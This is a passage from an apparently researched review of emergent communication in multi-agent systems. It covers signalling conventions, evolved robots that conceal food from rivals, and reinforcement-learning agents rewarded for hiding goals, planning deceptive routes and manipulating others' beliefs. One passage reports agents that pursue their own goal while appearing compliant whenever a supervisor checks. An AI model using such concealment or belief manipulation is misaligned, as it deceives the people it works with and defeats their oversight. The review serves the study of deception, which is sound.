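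Passing was informative too, since hands that opened with a pass were only about half as strong as average. This signal by inaction depended on how the researchers set the rewards. If both players passed at the start, Tian and colleagues usually penalised them by the score they could have earned. Without this penalty, players passed unless they were very confident in their hands.

The test used 30,000 new deals, with results averaged over six training runs. Agents that ignored their partners improved quickly at first, but the full method overtook them after about 400 rounds of learning. Agents with a belief network but no bonus ended up bidding better than those that ignored their partners, though in the later stages they learned more slowly than agents with the bonus. Informative bidding therefore seems to help the score even when it isn't rewarded directly, and the bonus makes it easier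 to learn. The full method also beat a version that trained the belief network only once, so the agents benefited from readjusting to each other.

Tian and colleagues used the same bonus in a task much like Mordatch and Abbeel's guiding experiment. A guide knew which of three landmarks a listener had to reach, and both earned more the closer the listener got to it. With the bonus, the guide learned to approach the right landmark and the listener learned to follow. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks.

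Mordatch and Abbeel's agents learned to guide without such a bonus. The training methods may explain the difference. Mordatch and Abbeel made their whole simulation differentiable, so they could calculate during training how a small change in the guide's movement would affect the listener and the shared reward. Tian and colleagues trained the guide and listener separately in this task. A movement that helps both agents may therefore never emerge if the guide has to discover its value by trial and error while the listener still ignores it.

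### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build a pile in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give one of a limited number of hints. A hint identifies all of another player's cards of one colour or number, and it must be true.

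Suppose the red 1 is already on the table, and Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is red. The game has ten red cards, and two of the nine that remain are 2s. If Ben takes the hint literally and ignores the other cards he can see, the probability that he can play this one is 2/9, or about 22%. But Ben also knows that Ana can see the card and that hints are scarce. If their convention is to give such hints only for cards that are ready to play, he can infer that it is a red 2.

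Ben therefore learns more from Ana's choice of hint than from the hint itself. Ana could also use the convention to mislead him without lying. If the card were a red 4, the same hint would be true, but Ben would try to play the card and fail. Ana would gain nothing from this because they share a score.

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues developed a method for learning such conventions and tested it on Hanabi. In this method, an imagined public player, who knows only what everyone knows, chooses a rule that assigns an action to every possible private hand. Everyone knows the rule, so when a player acts, the others can rule out the hands that would have led to a different action. For example, if the rule assigns one action to card 1 and another to card 2, a single move reveals the card. The two-card game that Tian and colleagues used comes from this work.

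This kind of convention works only with partners who know it. If Ben had learned that a colour hint means "keep this card", he would keep the red 2. Agents from two separately trained teams can misunderstand each other even if each team plays well on its own.

### Movements that cost energy

Suppose agents have five intents to communicate and five symbols that take no energy to send. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match them, all equally good, so separately trained agents will rarely choose the same one. Signalling by movement offers one solution because some movements take more energy than others.

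Suppose there are two intents, which occur 70% and 30% of the time, and two movements, which take 1 and 2 units of energy. A code that uses the lower-energy movement for the more common intent takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 units on average, while the opposite code takes 1.7. Agents that try to save energy should therefore choose the first code even if they have never met. This works only if the intents differ in frequency and the movements differ in energy. If both intents were equally common, either code would take 1.5 units on average, and if both movements took the same energy, the two codes would again be equally good.

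*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) studies signalling by agents with jointed bodies in a simulated three-dimensional world. A sender moves its joints only to communicate one of several intents, and an observer has to work out which. Training rewards correct guesses and penalises energy use, and random noise in the movements forces senders to use clearly different movements for different intents.

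With ten intents, agents learned to understand their training partners almost perfectly, but understanding strangers was much harder. An observer that saw only how much energy each movement took, and had trained on many other senders, interpreted strangers correctly about 34% of the time, no better than if it had always guessed the most common intent. Accuracy reached about 61% in the best version, in which senders first learned to use little energy and then trained with partners that saw their whole movement. The observer of strangers still saw only the energy. Even this result depended on the researchers telling the observer which feature to look at.

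Bullard and colleagues (2021) studied a simpler version of the same problem, using a robot on a grid. The harder form has five intents and 17 possible actions. One action carries the smallest penalty, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with equal penalties within each group. Agents have a reason to use a particular group for a particular intent, but no reason to choose one action within that group over another. After ordinary training, receivers assigned the correct intent an average probability of 0.95 with training partners and 0.24 with strangers.

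Bullard and colleagues solved this by identifying interchangeable actions. Their algorithm trains several pairs of agents and searches for action swaps that turn one pair's code into another's. It then trains new pairs while randomly applying those swaps, so the receiver learns to respond to an action's cost group instead of the particular action. These agents scored 0.93 with both partners and strangers. The score with strangers fell to 0.27 when Bullard and colleagues removed the energy costs, and to 0.20 when they made all the intents equally common, with or without energy costs.

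Energy makes these codes easier to share but not more credible, because each movement takes the same energy whether it is truthful or not. A movement therefore can't prove anything the way education does in Spence's account.

Agents can also use gestures that their audience already knows. In *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents*, Deichler, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated human figure to point by rewarding it for resembling recordings of a person and for lining up its forearm with the target. People in virtual reality then had to identify the object it was pointing at. This is a useful way to make robots understandable, but the pointing didn't emerge from a need to communicate, because the training rewarded it directly.

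### When one action has two purposes

Some researchers prefer implicit communication for practical reasons. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) points out that explicit messages add overhead and may be impossible where bandwidth is limited. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of 29 publications, Christoph Wittner finds renewed interest in the approach but describes two drawbacks. Observers may find it hard to tell a signal from a side effect of ordinary behaviour. An action that must both serve the task and carry information may also not be the best choice for either, so agents that rely on implicit signals often perform worse than agents that exchange messages.

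The second drawback is plausible, but Wittner supports it with a single source whose results are more favourable. In *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) let agents share information at the start of training while each learned to reconstruct it from its own experience. They then gradually replaced the shared information with the reconstructions until the agents received no messages. These teams performed about as well as teams that still communicated, and sometimes better. An agent might be able to infer the missing information from what it sees anyway, so the teams' success doesn't necessarily mean that the agents signalled through their actions.

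Most movement experiments can't test this trade-off because the signalling agent has no other task. Tian and colleagues' guide earns a reward only for where the listener goes, and Bullard and colleagues' jointed bodies move only to communicate. In the pursuit game, a good position for catching the evader is also the one that teammates need to see, so the pursuers may not have to give up anything to inform each other.

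Bridge is a better test because each bid raises the minimum for the next, and the last bid becomes a contract the players have to fulfil. A pair that keeps bidding to exchange information can therefore commit itself to winning more rounds than its cards allow. Tian and colleagues gave the bonus for informing a partner a high weight at first and reduced it during training, so the score mattered more once the agents had developed a convention.

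## Artificial evolution of misleading signals in robots and simulated populations

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's network according to the rewards that follow its actions. Artificial evolution, in its simplest form, leaves each network unchanged during the agent's life. A string of bits, called the genome, sets the strength of every connection, and the experimenter scores the agent's total performance without identifying which actions earned the score. The best performers supply the genomes for the next generation, which are altered by random changes (mutation) and by swapping parts between pairs (crossover). A signal spreads if the agents that produce it leave more copies of their genomes than other agents do, even though no individual learns.

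Experimenters can also vary how closely robots' interests align by changing how related the robots are. A robot that helps its clone helps copies of its own genes, so related robots share interests even when each is scored separately. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, define relatedness, r, as the probability that the robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. If a group contains seven clones and one unrelated robot, 42 of the 56 pairs of sender and receiver are clones, so r is 0.75. According to Hamilton's rule, a helpful act spreads when r × b is greater than c, where b is the benefit to the receiver and c is the cost to the helper. If a signaller loses 1 point by sharing a food source and the receiver gains 2, sharing spreads only when r is above 0.5.

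### Lights near food and poison

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Each robot could switch on a blue light without penalty. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

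The blue light was a message channel with a single symbol, but it also showed where the sender was. The robots' cameras detected only red and blue light, so a robot that switched its light off largely hid its position.

Each robot's network had 30 connections, which linked ten inputs directly to three outputs. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks and the third controlled the light. Floreano and colleagues started with random genomes and ran 500 generations of 100 colonies. The colonies contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and compared the results with those of colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

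| Colony members | Selection | Where robots used the light | Performance compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison, depending on the run | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison, depending on the run | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food in all 20 runs | Lower |

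Honest signals evolved when the robots were related or when selection acted on whole colonies. Colony selection aligns the interests of even unrelated robots, because they succeed or fail together. Only unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved what Floreano and colleagues call deceptive signals. In 17 of the 20 runs with these robots, they still tended to approach blue light, although their rivals mostly emitted it away from the food.

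Among clones selected by colony, the honest code of signalling near food earned an average score of 259.6, compared with 197.0 for signalling near poison. Yet none of these runs switched codes in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have broken the code. In the other two honest conditions, robots that used the poison code signalled much less consistently, and four runs switched to the food code.

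In the 2010 experiments, Mitri and colleagues varied relatedness more finely. They used groups of eight, always selected the best individuals, and ran 30 trials at each of five levels of relatedness (r = 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1). As relatedness rose, the light became a more reliable guide to the food (correlation 0.58) and performance improved (0.64), although it levelled off between r = 0.75 and r = 1. When the robots couldn't see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on performance, so the improvement depended on signalling. The total amount of signalling didn't change significantly with relatedness, so counting signals alone would not have revealed the difference.

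### How robots came to hide the food

Robots approached a light even though their rivals used it mostly away from food. Floreano and colleagues suggested that the attraction evolved earlier, when the light still revealed the food's location by accident. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using unrelated robots selected as individuals.

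The researchers first made every robot switch its blue light on at random, half the time. As the robots became better at finding food and staying there, more of the light came from near the food. After nine generations, robots were significantly attracted to blue light. The light was an implicit signal at this stage, because its information came only from where the robots gathered to feed.

To measure this information, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue light they contained. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If these proportions are p₁ to p₄, the index is

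I = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ p ln p

It is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any of the ranked quarters and 1 when the food is always in the same one.

In a second experiment, the robots' use of their lights could evolve. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. If the other three quarters were equally likely, this would mean the food lay in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The index then fell steeply until about generation 46, and from generation 53 robots used their lights less near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never used their lights near food, but the information never fell to zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light.

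Mitri and colleagues explain the incomplete suppression by a feedback between senders and receivers:

1. Robots gather at the food with their lights flashing at random, so blue light shows where the food is.
2. Robots that approach blue light find food sooner, and this response spreads.
3. A robot that lights up at the food now attracts competitors, so robots that stay dark there do better.
4. As more robots stay dark, the light becomes less informative and the attraction to it weakens.
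5. Lighting up at the food then attracts fewer competitors and costs less. Selection against it becomes too weak to remove all the mutations that bring it back.

The evidence for the last step is modest. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the average correlation was only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. Weak selection is consistent with the variation that remained, since 11.2% of robots still lit up more than half the time they were near food, and about a third were repelled by blue light.

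Crowding at the food also preserved some of the information in the robots' lights. Suppose eight robots are at the food and have their lights on 12% of the time, while two are elsewhere and have theirs on half the time. Each group has about one light on at any moment, on average, but the food area covers only 2.4% of the arena, so the light is far more concentrated there. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250, robots used their lights near food 8% of the time instead of 12%. The information didn't change significantly, because the robots had also become better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

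### Hiding food or misdirecting rivals

A robot conceals information if it switches off its light at the food, and deceives its rivals if it switches the light on elsewhere to draw them away. The index I, like mutual information, can't distinguish a light that usually points towards the food from one that usually points away. In the 2009 experiment, the robots were still attracted to blue light, which suggests that it still pointed weakly towards the food. This fits concealment better than deception.

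In the 2007 experiment, unrelated robots did worse than colonies without lights. Concealment alone doesn't explain this, because those colonies had no information from lights to lose. In the 2010 experiment, unrelated robots that could see blue light also did worse than robots that couldn't. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the loss of accidental information about the food, but robots that couldn't see the light couldn't have used that information. Lights away from the food probably drew some robots in the wrong direction, and the extra visual input may also have made good foraging harder to evolve.

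An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping one robot's light off whenever it was away from food and leaving everything else unchanged. If its rivals then reached the food sooner and its own score fell as a result, its light had been misleading them to its advantage.

### Starting from an existing cue

*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020) explains that communication is hard to evolve because a signal and a useful response to it have to appear together. Either one may be useless or harmful alone, so selection can easily remove it. In the foraging experiments, ordinary feeding behaviour overcame this problem by making the light informative before any robot had evolved to use it as a signal.

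Body movement can also serve as a signal, without any light. Marocco and Nolfi (2006) describe experiments in which Quinn and colleagues evolved a team of robots to move around while staying close together. The robots had only proximity sensors and no message channel, but they evolved a simple form of implicit communication through their movements. Because they had a joint task, this is evidence of nonverbal coordination, not deception. De Greeff and Nolfi (2010) studied both implicit and explicit signals in *Evolution of Implicit and Explicit Communication in Mobile Robots*.

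Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, studied a more direct way to start from an existing cue, which is to let agents copy it. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Half the signals a listener receives come from the food itself and are always correct. The rest come from an untrained partner and are random. The listener can't tell them apart. When it receives the signal for "right", the probability that the food is on the right is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it learns to follow the signal. The partner then has a reason to send that signal when it finds food on the right.

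Cope and McBurney also show why agents may otherwise never start communicating. In their model, a speaker can either signal or do work that earns the team u, and the listener earns the team 1 for guessing which of n possibilities is true. A team that never communicates can earn u + 1/n, which is 0.85 if u is 0.6 and n is 4. Perfect communication would earn 1, but when a team has just started signalling, selection will favour the silent team unless the listener guesses correctly more than 85% of the time when the speaker signals. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so small improvements on it aren't enough. If the listener already responds usefully to a cue, only the speaker has to change.

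In one experiment, two agents on a grid had to reach the same resource to collect it. The resource sometimes gave off a signal, and in some versions the agents could copy that signal. With artificial evolution, only three of ten runs succeeded in each condition, but copying helped in those runs. With reinforcement learning, all the runs succeeded.

| Resource signals the agents could copy | Average final reward | Standard deviation between runs |
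|---|---|---|
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 |
| One of five | 11.90 | 1.26 |
| All five | 8.51 | 0.91 |

The clearer effect of copying was to make results more consistent. With ten runs per condition and such a large spread when copying was impossible, the averages don't establish that it also improves the final reward. Agents that could copy every signal improved earliest but finished with the lowest average, probably because they couldn't tell a partner's signal from a resource's. In the version with one shared signal, agents copied more as their performance rose and less after it levelled off.

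Agents could also copy signals to deceive. Cope and McBurney mention spiders that lure male moths by imitating the scent of females, and harmless moths that deter bats by imitating the sounds of toxic ones. Their own agents shared a reward, so they had no reason to mislead each other. If either agent could collect a resource alone and keep the reward, it could send the resource's signal from an empty square to draw its rival away from a real one. Cope and McBurney didn't test this, but it follows from their account of why listeners respond. The rival would keep following the signal as long as it usually led to a resource, just as the receiver in the earlier food example believes liars because most senders are honest.

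### Evolved robots and agents that learn

These experiments show that misleading signals can spread without intent, planning or even learning. They are weaker evidence about how long deception would last among agents that learn during their lifetimes. A robot in the foraging experiments couldn't learn to ignore blue light after following it to an empty part of the arena, because its connections were fixed. The robots in the 2007 study remembered only whether they had recently touched food or poison. The population could adjust only over generations. Receivers that learn can adjust much sooner, as the team of agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study did when it resumed training and recovered most of its losses.

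Relatedness also has no exact counterpart in reinforcement learning. Giving two agents identical networks doesn't align their interests if training reinforces each agent's actions according to its own reward. An experimenter could approximate relatedness by rewarding each agent with its own score plus a fraction r of the others' scores. The agents are self-interested when r is 0 and like the prosocial agents in the negotiation game when r is 1. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) reports an effect like kin selection in swarms that learn socially, where robots may reduce their own chances of survival to help those with which they share information.

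The feedback that kept the robots from fully suppressing informative signals could plausibly occur in learning agents too. Random exploration during training could keep some of these signals in use, as mutation did among the robots.

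## Reinforcement learning experiments on hiding goals and misleading by action

The robots that went dark near food evolved to do so because it kept rivals away, although nobody had scored them for hiding. Reinforcement learning researchers have more often rewarded agents directly for hiding or misleading. Such experiments can show how an agent would mislead others and how well that would work, but not that the task alone would have led the agent to do it.

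### Rewarding an agent for hiding its goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent to reveal or hide its goal before it had met anyone who might be watching. At the start of each round, the agent finds out which of two goals earns a reward. An observer that joins after training doesn't know the goal and has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. The agent's training maximises

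E[r] + β × I(A; G | S)

Here r is the reward from the task, A is the agent's action, G is its goal and S is its current state. I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between action and goal for an observer that already knows the state. If the weight β is positive, the agent earns more by making its goal obvious, and if β is negative, it earns more by hiding it. The size of β determines how much task reward the agent will give up to do either.

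Strouse and colleagues calculate this information in the same way as causal influence, with the goal in place of the signal. In each state, they compare the agent's policy for its actual goal with its average policy over all goals, which is what an observer would expect without knowing the goal. If the agent steps towards its real goal with probability 0.9, the step reveals about 0.53 bits, as in the example with the guard. With β at −0.025, the penalty is about 0.013, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that goes straight up regardless of its goal reveals nothing and receives no penalty. Training also takes into account what the agent will reveal later, so the agent can choose a route that keeps its next steps ambiguous too.

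Strouse and colleagues also tried a version that uses I(S; G), the information that the agent's position gives about its goal. This version suits an observer that can see where the agent is but not what action it is taking.

The first test of both versions used a five-by-five grid with one goal in each top corner. Agents with a positive β immediately moved sideways towards their goal, while those with a negative β went up as far as they could before turning. Hiding the goal didn't slow them down, because the grid has many equally short routes.

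The agents were then frozen, and ten observers were trained to race each one to the goal. Only the best observer for each agent was kept. These observers took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the agent hid it than when the agent revealed it, and they lost the race more often. The result shows that concealment can work even against observers that have learned from watching the same agent, because they can't reverse a signal that carries no information.

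In a second game, the agents needed a key to get through one of two doors and could carry only one. The informed agent could pick up a key that fitted only its own door, or hide its goal by going further for a master key that opened both. The observer started closer to the doors, so it would win if it knew early which one to go to. Agents without a penalty for revealing information always took the shortest route, and observers beat or tied them almost every time. With the penalty (β = −0.25), agents learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and observers beat or tied those agents much less than half the time.

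This is concealment, and the method can't reward anything more, because mutual information doesn't distinguish misleading steps from honest ones. The agent had no rival during training, so the hiding came only from the penalty, not from competition, even though it later helped the agent win.

### Routes that delay recognition

Research on deceptive path planning deals with the same problem over longer routes. The driver of a cash van, for example, might want to keep robbers from working out the destination until the van is almost there. Masters and Sardina formalised the problem in 2017 with the "last deceptive point", the last place on a route where the real destination doesn't yet look the most likely. Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* that the agent can head for a decoy or take an ambiguous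 route that conceals where it is going. Whaley's terms for these are simulation and dissimulation.

The planner needs a model of how the observer draws conclusions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, describe one that assumes people and robots usually take efficient routes. For each possible destination i, it adds up how much the agent's moves have wasted so far:

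Δᵢ = Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′)]

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect after action a if i were its destination. Each term in Δᵢ is zero for the best available move and negative for any other. The observer's probability for destination i is proportional to its initial probability times exp(Δᵢ). Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, and the route so far has wasted no reward if the destination is A but 2 units if it is B. The probability of A is then 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the route had wasted the same amount for both, the probability of A would stay at 0.5.

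An agent often has to take a detour to keep its goal ambiguous. Strouse and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Tsitsiklis and Xu, who showed that an agent generally has to accept more delay to become less predictable. Their proof assumes that the agent cares only about reaching its goal and the opponent only about identifying it.

How well a planned route deceives an observer depends on how accurately the planner models that observer. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) points out that earlier methods assumed an observer that couldn't interfere with the agent's surroundings. Most also assumed an observer that never learns. Cao, Xu and colleagues tried to correct this second assumption. In their version, the agent makes many trips. The observer sees the first part of each route and guesses the destination. After the trip, it sees the rest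 of the route, finds out the true destination and updates its neural network.

Cao, Xu and colleagues report that existing methods quickly become less effective against this observer, because it can learn a ruse that never changes. An agent that adjusts its policy after every trip does better, but it is always responding to the observer's previous guess. Their own method keeps these adjustments and, after several trips, also changes the policy from which the agent starts adapting. This lets the agent respond faster as the observer improves. In grid worlds, the method kept the observer guessing wrongly without making the routes much longer.

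This suggests that an agent can keep deceiving an observer that learns the true destination after every trip. However, the agent also learns after each trip what probability the observer gave each destination, which a real adversary would have no reason to reveal. Deception is also part of the objective, since the method trains the agent to lower the probability that the observer gives the true destination.

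The same is true of the experiments by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, in which a supervisor sees the agent only from time to time. They report that a robotic boat and a small drone could pursue a goal of their own while appearing to follow instructions whenever the supervisor checked.

### Rescue the General

Concealing a destination involves one agent and one observer. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, studied a harder problem, in which players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side. Their game, Rescue the General, has three teams, with four blue players, one green and one red in the main version. The blue players know where a general is, and at least two of them have to drag him to the edge of the map. The red player has to find the general and shoot him. The green player collects wood and gains nothing from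 the general's rescue or death.

| Outcome | Red's reward | Blue's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red kills the general | 10 | −10 |
| Blue rescues the general | −10 | 10 |
| Time runs out | 5 | −5 |

The green player earns 1 for each tree it harvests. Blue's 10 for a rescue includes small rewards for making progress along the way.

The game has no message channel, so players can only move or shoot, and they see no more than five or six squares in any direction. Each player has its own colour, so others can remember what it did earlier, but only the red team can see which team another player is on. The blue players therefore have to judge from behaviour whom to trust. Aitchison and colleagues also designed a vote for expelling suspects, as in Werewolf, but left it out because agents never learned to use it effectively.

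To reward deception, the researchers needed to estimate how an action would change what other players believed about the red player's role. They called their method Bayesian belief manipulation. It uses the ratio

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ P(z) π_z(a)

where π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a, and P(z) is the probability that the observer currently gives to that role. The sum covers all three roles. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies its probability that the player is red by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, so the red player gains when an action makes it look less red and loses when the action gives it away.

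Suppose a blue observer knows only the team sizes. Of the other five players, one is red, one is green and three are blue, so it starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The calculation below uses invented figures for how often each role takes two actions.

| Red player's action | Chance for red, green and blue | ρ | Observer's new probability of red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.57 | 0.71 | −1.27 |
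| Steps towards a tree | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | +0.88 |

The real calculation has to allow for what the observer knows. If a red player shoots at the general, the shot is strong evidence that the player is red only if the observer realises that the player could see the general. So the red player has to predict what the observer thinks a red, green or blue player would do in its position. Aitchison and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, using the other players' actual predictions as the correct answers. The network only calculates the bonus, so the agents play without it after training. Tian and colleagues used a similar bonus in bridge, but theirs rewarded agents for making a partner's beliefs more accurate.

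Red can earn a positive bonus on average only by exploiting an observer's mistake about what red knows or how red players act. Limited vision makes such mistakes likely in this game. Suppose instead that the observer knew exactly what red could see and how red players behave. The average of −log ρ over red's own actions would then be minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between red's policy and the average policy over all roles. This divergence is the same kind of quantity that Strouse and colleagues penalise, and it can't be negative, so the average bonus couldn't be above zero. Red could do no better than behave like the average player, which would conceal its role without creating a false belief.

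### Agents with and without the deception bonus

Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents in which the red player received the bonus and four in which it received only the game's rewards. They weighted the bonus to make up about a quarter of red's reward, and phased it in so that red could first learn the game. The figures below are averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure at the end of training | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
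|---|---|---|
| Probability that blue players gave to others' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the bonus was very effective at manipulating beliefs. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the two confidence intervals overlap and each group had only four runs. They also calculate that a blue player who relied only on its own role and the team sizes would score 0.659, and infer that the deceptive red player left blue worse informed than if blue had seen nothing. But 0.659 is within the confidence interval for those blue players, and it may be too high. The averages are geometric means, and with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the other roles, such a player would score only about 0.45 across all six players. If the lower figure is right, blue still learned something from what it saw.

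The difference in scores is clearer. A score of −10 would mean that blue rescued the general every time. Judging by the rewards, red prevented a rescue in about 6–9% of games without the bonus and 14–19% with it, depending on how many of those games ended in a kill rather than a timeout. The bonus roughly doubled red's success, although red still usually lost. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but eventually did as well as before.

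Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either worth less in this game than they had expected or too hard for red to learn. The scores favour the second explanation, because red won more often with the bonus. A better strategy was therefore available, but red had not learned it from the game's rewards alone. The bonus may, however, have helped red in some way other than by misleading blue.

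Blue players learned to make their role obvious, as expected of agents that have to find their teammates. Green players started out honest but, surprisingly, became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass as green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green and forced green to hide its role to survive.

If this is right, green's deception emerged from the task, unlike red's. But the explanation depends on red pretending to be green, which red learned to do only with the bonus, so the researchers may have indirectly caused green's deception by rewarding red. The evidence is also indirect, because Aitchison and colleagues measured the bonus green would have received, which estimates how its actions should affect others' beliefs. They don't report whether blue misidentified green more often or whether green survived longer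 as a result.

### A buyer and a suspicious seller

Deception can also follow from ordinary payoffs when an agent knows how another agent will interpret its actions. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a buyer-seller game that gives no bonus for hiding or misleading. Schulz, Alon and colleagues also presented the work at a workshop as *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*, where theory of mind means the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

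The game has three stages. First, the buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The buyer earns the value it places on that fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees this choice and both distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit. Next, the seller sets a price for each fruit. Finally, the buyer buys one and earns that fruit's value minus its price, while the seller earns the price. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

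Alon and colleagues compared players that reason to different depths. A naive buyer makes each choice separately. A trusting seller assumes the buyer is naive and infers its preferences from its first choice. A planning buyer works out how the trusting seller will react, and a sceptical seller assumes it faces a planning buyer.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away, the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. Assume also that buyers always choose the better option, although in the original model they choose with some randomness. A naive buyer walks to the orange. A trusting seller infers that the orange must be worth at least 9 to the buyer and charges 9 for it.

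If the buyer takes the apple instead, the trusting seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 1. Every value from 1 to 10 is then equally likely, so if the seller charges m for the apple, with m at least 1, its expected revenue is (10 − m)(2m − 1)/9. This is highest when the seller charges 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. A sceptical seller knows that any buyer that plans ahead would take an apple this close, so it learns nothing from the choice and charges 5 for each fruit.

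| Buyer's first choice | Seller | First payoff | Price of the orange | Payoff from buying it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Trusting | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | Trusting | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Apple | Sceptical | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Taking the apple raises the buyer's total from 1 to 4.25 with a trusting seller, and most of that gain remains when the seller is sceptical. In this example, the buyer gains mainly by hiding its love of oranges, and making the seller falsely believe that it likes apples adds only another 0.25.

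Other cases involve more deception. When the apple is 7 steps away, a naive buyer takes it if its value is above 7, but a planning buyer takes it only if its value is above about 7.5. A planning buyer that values the apple at 7.3 is therefore more likely to take the orange. The trusting seller then wrongly infers that the apple is probably worth less than 7 to the buyer, and sells it too cheaply.

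Alon and colleagues also modelled a buyer that plans around the sceptical seller. This buyer could gain only slightly more by misleading the seller, mainly when the two fruits were about equally far away. If it honestly chose a distant fruit that it liked, the seller would charge even more for that fruit, so the buyer had to keep behaving much like the one the seller expected.

This is evidence that rewards can produce both deceit and distrust without a special bonus. Alon and colleagues attribute both to the combination of theory of mind and conflicting interests, because neither is enough alone. But the researchers built in the theory of mind by giving each player a model of an opponent that reasons one level less deeply. Players calculated their best moves from that model instead of learning by trial and error, and the buyer and seller met only once. Each extra level of reasoning also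 makes the calculation much harder, so agents may not be able to reason this way in larger games.

Reasoning more deeply than the opponent doesn't always help either. In simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and so earned less. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) reports that agents investigating deception in a simulated society had to reason one level more deeply than the deceivers to dominate them. An investigator therefore needs to know roughly how deeply its opponents reason, since reasoning too little leaves it open to deception and too much can make it distrust honest partners.

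### Changing what another agent is rewarded for

All these deceivers influence what someone else observes. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, considers a more direct kind of influence, in which agents can change one another's rewards. In a method that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, for example, agent j learns from

r_j = (reward from the environment) + (sum of the incentives from other agents)

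Each agent learns which incentives to give. In the same year, Lupu and Precup developed a related method in which agents can give each other gifts. These methods help self-interested agents cooperate. In the game Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, so a group that picks everything destroys its own food supply. With incentives, agents can learn to leave some apples unpicked.

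Chelărescu argues that the same power allows manipulation. An agent with unlimited gifts could reward others for not exploring the orchard and keep most of the apples for itself. The other agents couldn't refuse the gifts and would learn from them just as they learn from a reward for eating an apple, so the first agent wouldn't need to send a message or make a misleading movement.

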